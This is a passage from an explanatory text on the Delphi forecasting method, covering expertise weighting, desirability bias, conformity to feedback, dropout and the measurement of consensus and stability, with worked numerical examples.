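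Self-ratings also varied with the setting. Brockhoff's bankers chose the top two expertise ratings more often in anonymous Delphi sessions than in face-to-face groups, where other members sometimes asked for their ratings.

One partial remedy is to define each point on the scale by something panellists have done. A 5 might mean that the panellist has published on the question, a 3 that they have read research on it, and a 1 that they know it only from the news. But publishing is normal for academics and rare for engineers in companies, so even this scale favours some fields. Another partial remedy is to divide each rating by the average rating in the panellist's discipline. In the example, this makes every weight equal and returns the forecast to 2041. It removes any bias between fields, but also any real difference in their knowledge.

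### Test questions and other sources of weights

Facilitators can test panellists instead of asking them to rate themselves. Brockhoff describes an early attempt in which researchers combined test questions, a check on professional vocabulary, the quality of panellists' comments, their attentiveness, and a measure of optimism that used a price list for old phonograph records.

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the best-known current method. Experts answer questions from their own field whose true values the facilitator knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value, and a middle figure that the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. If an expert is well calibrated, then of twenty true values, about one should fall below the range, nine between the bottom of the range and the middle figure,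 nine between the middle figure and the top, and one above the range. Statistical accuracy is the probability that chance would produce a mismatch at least as large as the expert's if the stated probabilities were right. A perfect match scores 1. If four true values fall below the ranges, four fall above and the other twelve split evenly around the middle figures, the score is about 0.006.

An expert could score well on statistical accuracy just by giving very wide ranges, so the method multiplies that score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are. The product is the expert's weight, but anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off gets a weight of zero. Because the method compares experts' answers with the true values instead of with their colleagues' answers, a score means roughly the same thing in engineering as in economics.

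Scoring people by their average error would be fragile. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports that experts' percentage errors have very fat tails, meaning that enormous misses are common enough to dominate an average. Using ranges limits this problem, since a miss counts the same however large it is. The method still depends heavily on the choice of test questions, because ten questions on sensor prices would favour the engineers, while ten on how fast firms adopt new machines would favour the economists.

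Skill on test questions also has to carry over to the forecast. In Brockhoff's experiment, skill on facts did not carry over to forecasts. In the first round, the Delphi group of seven had a typical error of 13 per cent on facts and 44 per cent on forecasts, while the group of eleven had 24 per cent on facts and 12 per cent on forecasts. Each group had its own random selection of at most ten questions of each kind, so some of the reversal may be due to chance. A forecast about 2045 is even further removed from the test questions, because every available test question concerns the past or the near future.

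Colleagues can also rate one another's expertise, but their ratings may be no more objective than self-ratings. *Group Judgment Technology* warns that people tend to nominate experts who share their opinions, so in a panel with more engineers than economists, peer ratings could give the engineers' views even more weight.

Weighting by discipline instead assumes that the facilitator knows which training helps. RAND's researchers expected science students to do better than humanities students on almanac questions. Dalkey reported the opposite, but his figures show it only for men. Male humanities students ranked on average at the 75th percentile for accuracy and male physical scientists at the 44th. Among women, humanities students came last, at the 26th.

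## Desirability bias in panellists' forecasts

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an event more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one fears it. It can lead panellists who know their field well to forecast badly. Test questions are unlikely to reveal it, since few people have a preferred answer to a question such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021), a paper in formal logic, describes a wishful thinker as someone who systematically believes what she strongly desires unless she has a reason to believe the contrary. Other panellists can supply such reasons in their rationales, but only if someone on the panel is inclined to write them.

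Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, group desirability bias with framing (the effect of a question's wording) and anchoring (the influence of a starting figure) as biases that affect panellists' first estimates. They treat the bandwagon effect separately because it acts when panellists see feedback and revise. The answers that the facilitator summarises after the first round therefore already reflect panellists' wishes.

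### Wishing, working for and advocating

Suppose the roboticist on the taxi panel wants driverless taxis and sincerely believes they have an 80 per cent chance of carrying most passengers by 2035. If someone with the same evidence but no preference would say 50 per cent, the extra 30 points are desirability bias.

But the roboticist may know that several companies have raised money, ordered vehicles and applied for permits. An outcome becomes more likely when capable people work for it, so someone who knew about the orders but was indifferent to the outcome might also say 80 per cent. The high forecast would then reflect other people's wishes, but it would not be biased.

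The roboticist may also believe 50 but write 80 as advocacy, hoping that a confident forecast will persuade the city to change its traffic rules. Schifano and Niederberger list personal and institutional interests among the influences on panellists' judgments, and anonymity makes advocacy less risky because nobody can later hold the roboticist to the forecast. Organisers can also advocate through their choice of whom to invite. In slides on manipulating Delphi studies, Karlheinz Steinmüller of the German foresight company Z_punkt lists one method as inviting only experts whose opinions the organiser already knows.

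In all three cases, the facilitator sees a panellist who wants an outcome and calls it likely. Rationales can help identify panellists who are working to bring the outcome about, since a facilitator can check whether the vehicle orders exist. They are much less useful for detecting advocacy, because an advocate will give the same arguments as a panellist who sincerely believes the outcome is likely.

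Social desirability bias is a different problem from desirability bias. Nasa and colleagues use the term for when panellists endorse whatever seems professionally or ethically proper, even if they privately disagree. A doctor might do this when asked about patient involvement, without wanting or fearing any future event.

### Evidence from Delphi studies

*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) is the main study of this bias in Delphi. It analysed data from six Delphi studies whose panellists had judged projections (short statements about the future). Panellists systematically gave higher probabilities to projections they wanted, and lower probabilities to those they did not want, than to those they felt neutral about. The bias decreased over the rounds but did not always disappear.

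This pattern fits wishful thinking, but it would also appear if the developments panellists wanted were more likely because people were working towards them. The pattern did not hold in one European study of AI, where panellists thought the policies they wanted were unlikely. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) that direct evidence for the bias outside Delphi is also more mixed than its familiarity suggests.

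The COVID-19 football survey by Beiderbeck and colleagues, reported in Beiderbeck's doctoral dissertation (2023), provides a later test. Panellists rated the desirability of 15 projections from 1 to 5. For seven of them, they also estimated the probability that the projection would come true by the end of 2022, in steps of ten percentage points. Desirability and probability were positively correlated for all seven, and the correlation was statistically significant for four. Most of the correlations were modest, such as 0.29 for clubs becoming more socially responsible and 0.27 for investors acquiring larger shares in clubs. The exception was the wide adoption of technology that lets players train individually at a distance, with a correlation of 0.60.

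For the other eight projections, panellists chose a date or "never". On four of them, panellists who expected the event at some point wanted it significantly more than those who answered "never". Among those who named a date up to the end of 2024, four correlations between desirability and timing were significant, two positive and two negative. Wishes therefore seem to have had a more consistent effect on whether panellists expected an event than on when they expected it.

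Panellists also differed by occupation on the projection about remote training. Academics gave it an average probability of 55 per cent and a desirability of 3.2, while people who worked for clubs gave it less than 40 per cent and a desirability of 2.3. The difference in probability was only marginally significant. Academics' enthusiasm for the idea may have raised their forecasts, or club staff's dislike of it may have lowered theirs. But clubs would be buying the technology, so their staff's low forecast may instead have reflected what they knew about the clubs' plans.

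### Adjusting a forecast for desirability

Ecken and colleagues propose a procedure to identify desirability bias after the survey and estimate how much it has affected the results. Beiderbeck and colleagues describe the procedure as adjusting panellists' probabilities using their desirability ratings. The adjusted figures are meant to be read alongside the originals.

A simplified version, which assumes a straight-line relation, shows the idea with the remote-training projection. The average probability was 43 per cent, the average desirability 2.6 and the correlation 0.60. Suppose that the standard deviations were 30 percentage points for probability and 1 point for desirability, which is roughly consistent with the interquartile ranges in the survey. The change in probability that goes with one extra point of desirability is then

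0.60 × 30 / 1 = 18 percentage points

A rating of 3 is neutral. For each point a panellist is above 3, the facilitator subtracts 18 from their probability, and for each point below 3, adds 18. Someone who rated remote training 5 and gave it 80 per cent comes down to 44. Someone who rated it 1 and gave it 10 per cent goes up to 46. The average for the whole panel becomes

43 + 18 × (3 − 2.6) ≈ 50 per cent

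The forecast rises because the panel as a whole slightly disliked the idea.

The adjustment also narrows the spread, but with a correlation of 0.60 the standard deviation falls by only a fifth, from 30 points to 24. If the interquartile range shrinks in proportion, it goes from 50 points to 40, still well above the 25 that Beiderbeck counted as consensus. Halving the range would require a correlation of about 0.87. When Beiderbeck applied the procedure of Ecken and colleagues to all seven projections, some averages changed but no further projection reached consensus. Beiderbeck attributed this to the short forecasting period, since Winkler and Moser hold that desirability bias is larger over long ones. A simpler explanation, given the arithmetic, is that most of the disagreement was unrelated to desirability, so removing the bias could not produce consensus.

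A more serious problem is that the adjustment treats the whole association as bias. Academics who had seen remote training work well might both want it and expect it for that reason, and the adjustment would then remove what they had learned. Causation may also run the other way, if people come to like what they think is inevitable.

### When the whole panel wants the same thing

Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer when experts strongly desire the same outcome. Feedback cannot remove this desire, because panellists see only the opinions of people who share it.

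Suppose an event has a 40 per cent chance of happening, and six panellists would all forecast this if they were indifferent to the outcome. Panellists who want the event to happen add 20 points, and those who oppose it subtract 20. After seeing the average forecast, each panellist moves halfway towards it.

| Panel | Average, both rounds | Gap between the sides, round 1 | Gap, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
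| Six want it | 60% | none | none |
| Five want it, one opposes it | 53% | 40 points | 20 points |
| Three want it, three oppose it | 40% | 40 points | 20 points |

In the panel of five and one, the gap between the sides halves but the average remains 13 points too high. If the one opponent gives way completely and the others stay put, the average rises to 60 per cent and becomes less accurate. A facilitator who measured the bias by the gap would report that the bias had disappeared. The decrease that Ecken and colleagues observed over the rounds is therefore hard to interpret, because panellists may have noticed their wishful thinking or just moved towards one another.

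The problem is even worse when all the panellists rate an event as equally desirable. Desirability then cannot correlate with their probability estimates, so an adjustment based on differences between panellists cannot correct the bias.

Two Delphi studies about food rely on the make-up of their panels to limit desirability bias. *How Will We Dine?*, on the future of haute cuisine, argues that a larger panel reduces the bias because its members are unlikely to share the same hopes. *Forecasting Food Innovations with a Delphi Study* considers the bias unlikely because its experts formed two factions, one favouring technological solutions and the other natural ones. However, a larger panel is just as biased as a small one if all its members share the same wish. Having two factions helps, but their errors cancel only if the factions are about equally large and their wishes about equally strong.

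Mixing disciplines may not offset desirability bias. A roboticist, a software engineer and an investor in driverless taxis come from three fields but may all want the same outcome. Tichy attributed top experts' optimism partly to their involvement in the technology. A panel on driverless taxis would gain more from a taxi drivers' representative than from another kind of engineer. The representative may be just as biased, but in the opposite direction, and has a motive to look for counterarguments the others overlook. Including people who are indifferent to the outcome also helps, because the facilitator can compare the other panellists' answers with theirs.

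An average desirability rating can't show whether a panel is mixed in this sense. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, experts rated scenarios at −0.04 on average, where zero was neutral. The standard deviation was 1.45, so many individual ratings were far from neutral. A facilitator needs to look at the ratings for each projection separately, preferably broken down by discipline.

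### Fear of an outcome

By the usual definition of desirability bias, people rate events they fear as less likely, as they did in the studies that Ecken and colleagues analysed. But fear can also raise a forecast, since a person who worries about an accident can probably picture many ways it could happen. *How Will We Dine?* notes that experts might answer according to their fears.

In the football survey, panellists most disliked the projection that at least one in ten lower-league clubs would go bankrupt, giving it an average desirability of 1.4. They also gave it the highest average probability of the seven projections, 66 per cent, so their shared dislike clearly did not lead them to dismiss it. Dread may have raised the figure, but clubs had just lost their income from matches, and someone indifferent to the outcome might have given a similar estimate. The correlation between desirability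 and probability was only 0.05, but this doesn't rule out an effect of dread, because nearly everybody disliked the prospect.

Recruitment can produce an alarmed panel even if nobody's feelings distort their forecast. Suppose 900 of 1,000 engineers put the chance of a serious accident at 5 per cent and the other 100 put it at 30 per cent, for an average of 7.5 per cent. If 50 of the worried engineers and 10 of the others become safety specialists, these 60 specialists will average about 26 per cent. A facilitator who invites only safety specialists will get a forecast more than three times the average for all 1,000 engineers. The same could happen with researchers who study the risks of AI.

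The specialists may still be right, since the worried engineers may have understood the danger before their colleagues did. Inviting engineers from outside the specialism would at least show how large the difference is, and rationales might show what the specialists know.

### Remedies and how well they work

The most common remedy is to ask panellists about desirability separately from probability. This may remind them that the two are different, and it gives the facilitator data for an adjustment, but it also lengthens the survey. *A look into the future of blockchain technology* omitted the question to make its questionnaire quicker and reduce dropout, though its panel still fell from 35 in the first round to 28 in the second. Beiderbeck and colleagues found the procedure of Ecken and colleagues laborious and recommend a simple statistical control for desirability, such as a plain correlation.

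The football survey used several other remedies. Its introduction warned panellists about biases, each projection came with two arguments for and two against, and panellists had separate boxes for their own arguments on each side. Four of the seven correlations were still significant, so these measures did not eliminate the association. They may have reduced it, but every panellist received the same treatment, so there was no comparison group. A proper test would randomly assign panellists to forms with or without the arguments against each projection.

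Another option is to use outside base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that experts who estimate a new drug's effect from little data tend, without careful guidance, to state the effect they want to see. It recommends training the experts, having the facilitator challenge their reasoning, and comparing their answers with "portfolio priors", expectations based on a wider set of drug projects. This advice comes from practice and does not show how much each step helps.

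Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, let forecasts be checked against outcomes. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for events outside the questioner's life. Markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as a relapse, were not overpriced.

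This may not be desirability bias, although it looks like it. Traders who had dealt with the person before had more reason to care, but they were no better or worse than strangers at picking the winning side. The traders may instead have lacked information, since they could see a stated goal but little of the person's progress. On a market's first day, they moved prices for outside events down towards the base rate, but hardly did so for personal goals. People may therefore neglect base rates when a question is about somebody's plan, as Delphi projections about a company's new technology often are.

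Chen and colleagues also used data from earlier markets to correct the prices in later ones statistically. This improved the forecasts by only 1.5 per cent, because the main fault was that prices did not distinguish the goals people would reach from those they would miss. An adjustment for desirability in a Delphi study has the same limit, since it can lower the probabilities of everything a panel hopes for without identifying which of those hopes will come true.

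## How feedback changes answers between rounds

Panellists who revise an answer after seeing feedback usually move it towards the middle of the group. Critics suspect that the resulting agreement is artificial. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), one such critic, Sackman, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

There are two accounts of why a panel converges. In the optimistic one, the better-informed panellists keep their answers, while the others, who know they were partly guessing, move towards those answers. In the other, panellists in the minority give way to the majority whether or not the majority is right.

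### Convergence with and without learning

Suppose the true answer to a question is 100, and five panellists answer 40, 60, 70, 100 and 110. The facilitator circulates the median, 70, and some panellists move halfway towards it.

| Who moves | Answers afterwards | Median | Mean | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40, 60, 70, 100, 110 | 70 | 76 | 70 |
| The two lowest | 55, 65, 70, 100, 110 | 70 | 80 | 55 |
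| The two highest | 40, 60, 70, 85, 90 | 70 | 69 | 50 |
| All four | 55, 65, 70, 85, 90 | 70 | 73 | 35 |

If only the two lowest move, the mean gets closer to the truth, because the two people who were nearly right keep their answers. If only the two highest move, the mean gets further from the truth. The answers converge in both cases, and slightly more in the second.

The median stays at 70 throughout. Panellists who move only part of the way towards the median never cross it, so their revisions can't correct a wrong median and only make it look more certain. The median can improve only if somebody moves past it or the panellist in the middle changes their answer. If the person who said 70 read a good argument for a higher figure and switched to 95, the median would become 95.

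Panellists can see how far their answers are from the median but not from the truth. If the median is 70 and the true answer is 100, a panellist who answered 110 is 40 from the median but only 10 from the truth, while one who answered 60 is 10 from the median and 40 from the truth. If the pull of the group grows with distance from the median, the more accurate panellist will feel it more. If the true answer were 70, however, the same pull would improve every answer that moved, and the improvement would not show whether panellists had learned something or just given way to the majority.

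In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023), Bolger, Rowe and colleagues use the title phrase for revisions that improve a judgment. RAND's early results suggested that such revisions prevail, since Dalkey reported that accuracy rose over the rounds wherever researchers could check it. Brockhoff's results with groups of bankers were less encouraging, because answers nearly always converged between the first round and the fifth, but the best results had usually appeared by the third.

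### False feedback

One way to separate the two accounts is for the facilitator to give panellists an invented group answer. This answer contains no information about the question, so any panellist who moves towards it is responding to what the majority supposedly thinks.

Hsu and Sandford (2007) describe in *The Delphi Technique* how Cyphert and Gant gave panellists false feedback on one statement in their 1971 Delphi study. The panellists first rated the statement below average, then rated it above average after receiving the feedback. Cyphert and Gant concluded that the technique could "be used to mold opinion as well as to collect [data]".

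Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer published a more detailed test in Linstone and Turoff's collection. Their 21 panellists, members of a transport planning class, rated the importance of nine goals for a new road link on a nine-point scale. After each round they saw a histogram of the answers and the mean. After the first round, the researchers altered the histogram for the goal of minimising construction and operating costs, to make the group seem to value it much less than it did. They chose this goal because it mattered and the class had largely agreed on it, and they expected the false figures to surprise most people.

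In the second round, a number of panellists lowered their ratings of the cost goal. The distribution for that goal changed by 38 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for each of the other eight. The researchers then circulated the genuine second-round answers. Many panellists apparently saw that the group was closer to their original view than they had thought, and went back to it. But the mean for the cost goal did not fully recover. It was 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the fourth, while the means for the other goals all rose or stayed the same.

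A lasting drop of about 0.3 points is small, and the experiment altered only one goal in one class. The temporary movement in the second round is better evidence that a number alone can shift answers, though it does not prove that anyone gave a rating they did not believe. A student who thought that most classmates cared little about costs may have concluded that they had overrated costs themselves. Both experiments also concerned opinions about what is good or important, where panellists have no fact to check their answers against.

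### Who changes an answer

Scheibe and colleagues also counted how many panellists moved towards the most common answer, leaving out the goal they had tampered with. The further panellists were from that answer, the more likely they were to move. Conformity could explain part of this, but some of it would happen without any feedback, because a person who gives an extreme answer through haste or a misreading will probably give a more ordinary one next time. About 15 per cent of the panellists who already held the most common answer also changed it, which suggests how unstable the ratings were.

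In the same collection, Mulgrave and Ducanis reported who changes their answers when the only feedback is statistical. They gave 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, a test of dogmatism, meaning resistance to changing one's beliefs. The students then answered questions about almanac facts, schools, and what certain American values would be in 1980 and what they should be. Before the second and third rounds, they saw the median, the interquartile range and their own previous answer.

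The most dogmatic students changed their answers more often than the least dogmatic, although Mulgrave and Ducanis had expected them to change least. In the second round, on questions about what values should be, 72 per cent of the most dogmatic students whose answers were outside the interquartile range changed them, compared with 59 per cent of the least dogmatic. Among students whose answers were inside the range, 13 per cent of the most dogmatic and 7 per cent of the least dogmatic changed them. Mulgrave and Ducanis suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority, and that these students treated the median as one because they had no other. No student had seen a reason for anyone else's view. Some may have changed their answers after thinking again, but that would not explain why students outside the range changed so much more often than those inside it.

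The hopeful account of feedback requires people who know more to change their answers less. Dogmatic students changed less on questions where their work as teachers made them experts, but only in the second round, and the least dogmatic students showed no such difference. In the transport class, Scheibe and colleagues found no significant link between how often panellists felt highly confident and how much they changed their answers.

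Later studies disagree about whether panellists with more expertise change their answers less. *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020) lists four publications that link greater expertise with fewer changes and three that found no such link. The direction of change is less disputed. Barrios and colleagues report that *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) found that panellists who changed their answers tended to move towards the majority. Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016) found the same in a real Delphi study of farming and forestry policy. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), who asked whether Delphi makes forecasts more accurate or simply induces consensus, also found a pull towards the majority.

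### The pull of a large majority

Barrios and colleagues provide the most data on such changes. They ran five Delphi studies on schizophrenia, one each for psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, occupational therapists and nurses. In the second round, panellists judged whether each of 160 to 184 categories, such as attention, was relevant to assessing or treating patients. In the third, they judged each category again after seeing their own earlier answer and the percentage of the panel that had called it relevant. The 628 people who completed both rounds changed only 11 per cent of their answers.

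Panellists were much more likely to change an answer when they disagreed with the group than when they agreed. On categories that at least 75 per cent of the panel had called relevant, the average panellist initially disagreed with the group about 12 per cent of the time. The published averages imply that panellists switched to the group's side in nearly half of these cases. When they already agreed with the group, they switched away only about 4 per cent of the time.

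Barrios and colleagues had no data on why people changed their answers, and the dissenters may not have felt pressured. Each round was meant to take about 15 minutes, or five or six seconds per category, so some dissenting answers were probably slips that people noticed when they saw the feedback. Other dissenters may have relied on the percentage instead of thinking because they had so little time.

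When a category had less than 75 per cent support, its support tended to fall in the next round. Barrios and colleagues interpret this as people abandoning a majority that looked weak. That fits categories with between 50 and 75 per cent support, but not those that fewer than half the panel called relevant, where a further fall was a move towards the majority. The instructions may explain both falls, because panellists were told to keep the final list as short as possible. Someone who saw that a category had 60 per cent support may have dropped it because it seemed a likely candidate for cutting, without changing their mind about its relevance to patients.

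Barrios and colleagues conclude that profession had no significant effect on changes of opinion, but their regression table suggests an exception. On categories below 75 per cent, social workers kept an answer that differed from the group's more often than psychiatrists did, by about 16 percentage points (standard error 4). That is a large difference, although the table has nearly a hundred coefficients and a few would look striking by chance. Each profession saw only its own colleagues' answers, so we can't tell from the five studies whether social workers would hold out as firmly against a majority of psychiatrists.

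### Numbers, reasons and facts

Facilitators can choose what feedback to send panellists between rounds. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists individual estimates, summary statistics and arguments as the main options. If panellists converge mainly because they see where the majority stands, this choice should matter a lot.

In an early RAND comparison, *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and then revise their answers. Telling people which percentile of the group their own answer fell in improved accuracy no more than giving them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles improved accuracy significantly, and people also changed more answers. A large number of changes is therefore not in itself a sign of conformity, because people with new information have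 good reason to revise.

Rationales seem to have a different effect. Barrios and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright in which people changed their opinions less after reading arguments than after seeing statistics. This does not necessarily contradict the RAND result. Panellists can examine an argument and reject it, but a median comes with no reasoning to examine. A fact that bears directly on an almanac question is harder to dismiss than either. Forecasts about the distant future rarely depend on such a fact, so the benefit RAND measured may be smaller there.

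Meijering and Tobi (*The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, 2016) compared statistical feedback with rationales in a Delphi study of real experts. They measured how many experts dropped out, how much opinions changed and how far agreement increased, and summed up the results as "mixed messages". The experts said they wanted both kinds of feedback but tended to find the rationales somewhat more useful. That is a reason to supply rationales, though people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

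A simpler measure is to remind panellists of their earlier answers. *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (Meijering and Tobi, 2018) reports a randomised trial in which only one of two groups saw their own first ratings in the feedback. Barrios and colleagues report that the reminder was associated with less change of opinion. Without it, a panellist who has forgotten an earlier rating may base a new one on the group's. But the reminder could also anchor panellists to a wrong first answer.

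For a mixed panel, the facilitator must also decide whose answers to show. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* tested feedback from people's own peer group only, from several groups shown separately, and from several groups combined. Peer feedback narrowed opinion more than combined feedback did, but only just significantly (p = 0.046), and the other two comparisons showed no significant difference. The number of items the panel kept did not clearly differ either. Opinions were already close in the first round, so there was little left to narrow. The result is at most weak evidence that people follow their peers more readily than a mixed group.

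Panellists' explanations suggest that they change their scores for several reasons. Fish and colleagues collected 2,298 reasons for changed scores in three health Delphi studies. The most common, given 482 times, was having had time to reflect. Another 424 responses described thinking about the question from someone else's position, and 291 of these attributed it to seeing other participants' scores. A nurse who raises a score after seeing that patients rated an item highly has learned something about what patients care about, even if no patient gave a reason. These answers probably understate conformity, because few people are likely to write that they wanted to fit in.

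Statistics without reasons are the riskiest feedback when the majority may be wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports the finding in its title from a laboratory version of Delphi in which people saw only the distribution of the group's answers before revising their own. If a question's obvious answer is false, that distribution will mostly show the false answer. The best protection seems to be giving people rationales from every side, any relevant facts, and a reminder of their own earlier answers. The evidence for this is modest because it comes from a few experiments, which often measured how much people changed their answers but not whether they were right to.

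The order of feedback may also matter. A facilitator could circulate the rationales first, let panellists revise their answers, and only then send the median. Revisions made before the median is sent could not be reactions to it, though panellists might still guess the majority view from the number of rationales on each side. Revisions made afterwards would give a rough measure of how much the median adds. Everyone who changes an answer should also explain why, including people with answers near the middle, whom the classical design exempts.

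### Dropout mistaken for persuasion

Dropout can narrow a panel's range of forecasts or enlarge a majority without anyone revising an answer. Suppose 100 panellists vote on whether cities should license driverless taxis, with 70 in favour and 30 against. Before the next round, seven supporters and twelve opponents drop out. The other 81 repeat their votes, 63 in favour and 18 against, so support rises from 70 to 78 per cent. A facilitator using a threshold of 75 per cent, a common choice, would announce a consensus. If all 100 had stayed, eight opponents would have had to change sides for support to reach 78 per cent.

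The inflated figure is then fed back to the panel, so the 18 remaining opponents learn that 78 per cent of the panel disagrees with them. If panellists switched at the rates seen in the schizophrenia studies for majorities above 75 per cent, about eight opponents would become supporters and about three supporters would become opponents, raising support to 84 per cent. Some people would really have changed their answers, but partly in response to a majority that dropout had enlarged.

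The risk grows with every round because the same people must keep answering, a problem that Hsu and Sandford list among Delphi's main weaknesses. If 100 people complete the first round and 85 per cent of those remaining return each later questionnaire, only about 61 will complete the fourth. Barrios and colleagues dealt with this by analysing only people who had answered both rounds being compared.

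Facilitators can show the difference by publishing how many of the people who answered both rounds stayed in favour, stayed against, switched to favour and switched to against. For the second round of the taxi vote, the counts would be 63, 18, 0 and 0, showing that nobody had been persuaded to switch. The same counts by discipline would show whether the lawyers had changed their minds or stopped replying.

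### What anonymity protects against

Anonymity weakens the influence of rank and lets people change their minds without losing face. It does less to weaken the influence of a majority, because people can be swayed by a majority without knowing who belongs to it.

Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that two kinds of pressure towards consensus remain in Delphi. Normative pressure comes from the wish to fit in, and informational pressure comes from treating other people's agreement as evidence. Anonymity does nothing to reduce informational pressure. It should weaken normative pressure, because nobody else can see who disagrees with the group, though panellists still know when they do.

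Giving way to informational pressure can be reasonable. If 16 of 20 competent people independently reach an answer different from yours, you are probably mistaken. But if the 16 share a training and have read the same papers, their agreement may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent judgments. In later rounds, the majority also includes people who have already moved towards it. Panellists who see only "80 per cent" cannot adjust for either effect, which is another reason to show answers by discipline.

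Bolger and Wright also warn that panellists may treat another person's confidence as a sign of status, even though it is a poor guide to expertise. Written rationales can therefore bring back some of the dominance that anonymity was supposed to remove, because confidence shows in the writing even without a name. In a mixed panel, rationales can also reveal who wrote them, as when the only lawyer writes about liability.

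Anonymity also leaves panellists open to deception by the facilitator. Students in the transport class could not check the false histogram because nobody knew what the others had answered. The same deception would have failed in an open meeting with a show of hands.

Anonymity may even make it easier for panellists to yield to the majority. In the transport class, the panellists who ended up closest to the most common answers were the least satisfied with the process and reported learning the least from the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues could not tell which caused which, but they worried that anonymous panellists might change their ratings without changing their views. An official who built the road according to the final ratings could then face opposition from the panellists themselves.

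## Measuring consensus and deciding when to stop

Consensus in a Delphi study means agreement that meets a threshold the facilitators have set. They choose the measure and can put the threshold almost anywhere. A literature review by von der Gracht (2012), *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, identified 15 types of measure for consensus, stability or both. Stability means that the distribution of answers changes little between two rounds, whether or not the panel agrees. The same answers can count as consensus by one measure and clear disagreement by another.

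### Ten engineers and ten lawyers

Suppose ten engineers and ten lawyers rate how responsible the maker of a driverless taxi should be for accidents, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). All the engineers answer 4 and all the lawyers answer 2. The median is 3, halfway between the two middle answers. Every answer is within one point of the median, but nobody chose it.

The simplest measure is the share of answers that fall in some band of the scale:

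share = answers in the band / all answers

The share is 20/20, or 100 per cent, if the band extends one point either side of the median, and zero if the band is the median alone.

As a formula, the IQR is

IQR = upper quartile − lower quartile

The interquartile range (IQR) here is 4 − 2 = 2. Facilitators commonly require an IQR of 1 or less on a five-point scale, so they would find no consensus.

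The coefficient of variation compares the spread of the answers with their average:

CV = standard deviation / mean

Dividing the standard deviation of 1 by the mean of 3 gives a coefficient of variation of 0.33. By a common rule of thumb, values up to 0.5 count as consensus.

The table adds a panel with the same two opinions but sixteen engineers and only four lawyers.

| Measure | Threshold for consensus | Ten engineers, ten lawyers | Sixteen engineers, four lawyers |
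|---|---|---|---|
| Within one point of the median | 90% or more | 100%: yes | 80%: no |
| On the median | more than 50% | 0%: no | 80%: yes |
| IQR | 1 or less | 2: no | 0: yes |
| CV | 0.5 or less | 0.33: yes | 0.22: yes |

The IQR detects the even split but misses the small minority, because the lawyers make up less than a quarter of the panel and their answers fall outside the middle half. The IQR is therefore zero, which looks like perfect agreement even though all the lawyers disagree with the rest of the panel. The band around the median detects the small minority but misses the even split. It is also unstable when a panel has two camps. If one of the ten engineers switches from 4 to 2, the median drops to 2, and the share of answers within one point of it falls from 100 per cent to 55.

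The coefficient of variation (CV) misses both splits and also depends on where the scale starts. If the same five options ran from 0 to 4, the evenly split panel would have a CV of 0.5 instead of 0.33. The CV is useless for forecasts in calendar years. The invented taxi panel's first-round answers ran from 2030 to 2080, but their standard deviation was tiny compared with their mean of about 2045, so the CV was less than 0.01.

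A bar chart of the answers would show both splits. Separate medians for engineers (4) and lawyers (2) would also show which groups disagreed.

### Agreement on rankings

When panellists rank a list instead of rating each item, facilitators often use Kendall's W. Suppose m panellists rank n items. The facilitator adds up the ranks that each item received, subtracts the average total from each total, squares the differences and adds them to get S. Then

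W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if every item ends up with the same total.

Suppose the ten engineers and ten lawyers rank four policies for driverless taxis. The engineers put safety tests first, compulsory insurance second, speed limits third and passenger surveys fourth. The lawyers put insurance first, tests second, surveys third and speed limits fourth. Tests and insurance each have a total of 30, and speed limits and surveys each have 70. The average total is 50, so S is 4 × 20² = 1,600 and

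W = 12 × 1,600 / (400 × 60) = 0.8

Facilitators usually regard a Kendall's W of 0.7 or more as strong agreement. The panel agrees on which two policies matter most but is evenly split on which should come first, and that may be what a government with money for only one policy wants to know. If the lawyers had reversed the engineers' whole list, W would have been 0, close to what random rankings would produce. A low W can therefore mean either that the panel is divided into two united camps or that its rankings follow no pattern.

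A statistically significant W means only that the rankings agree more than chance would explain, though some studies take it as evidence of consensus. With twenty panellists ranking four items, a W of about 0.13 is enough for significance. Von der Gracht found that Delphi researchers had made mistakes in statistical tests and in the assumptions behind them.

### Measuring stability

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, who gave the transport class false feedback, proposed measuring whether the group's answers had stopped changing. They compared the bar charts from two successive rounds. For each point on the scale, they took the difference between the number of panellists who chose it in one round and in the next, ignoring the sign. They added up these differences and halved the sum, because a person who moves from 4 to 2 changes two bars. Dividing by the number of panellists gives

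change = (sum of the differences / 2) / number of panellists

For the goal of making the road safe, the differences between the first and second rounds added up to 12. Half of that is 6, or 29 per cent of the 21 panellists. Between the second and third rounds they added up to 4, a change of 10 per cent.

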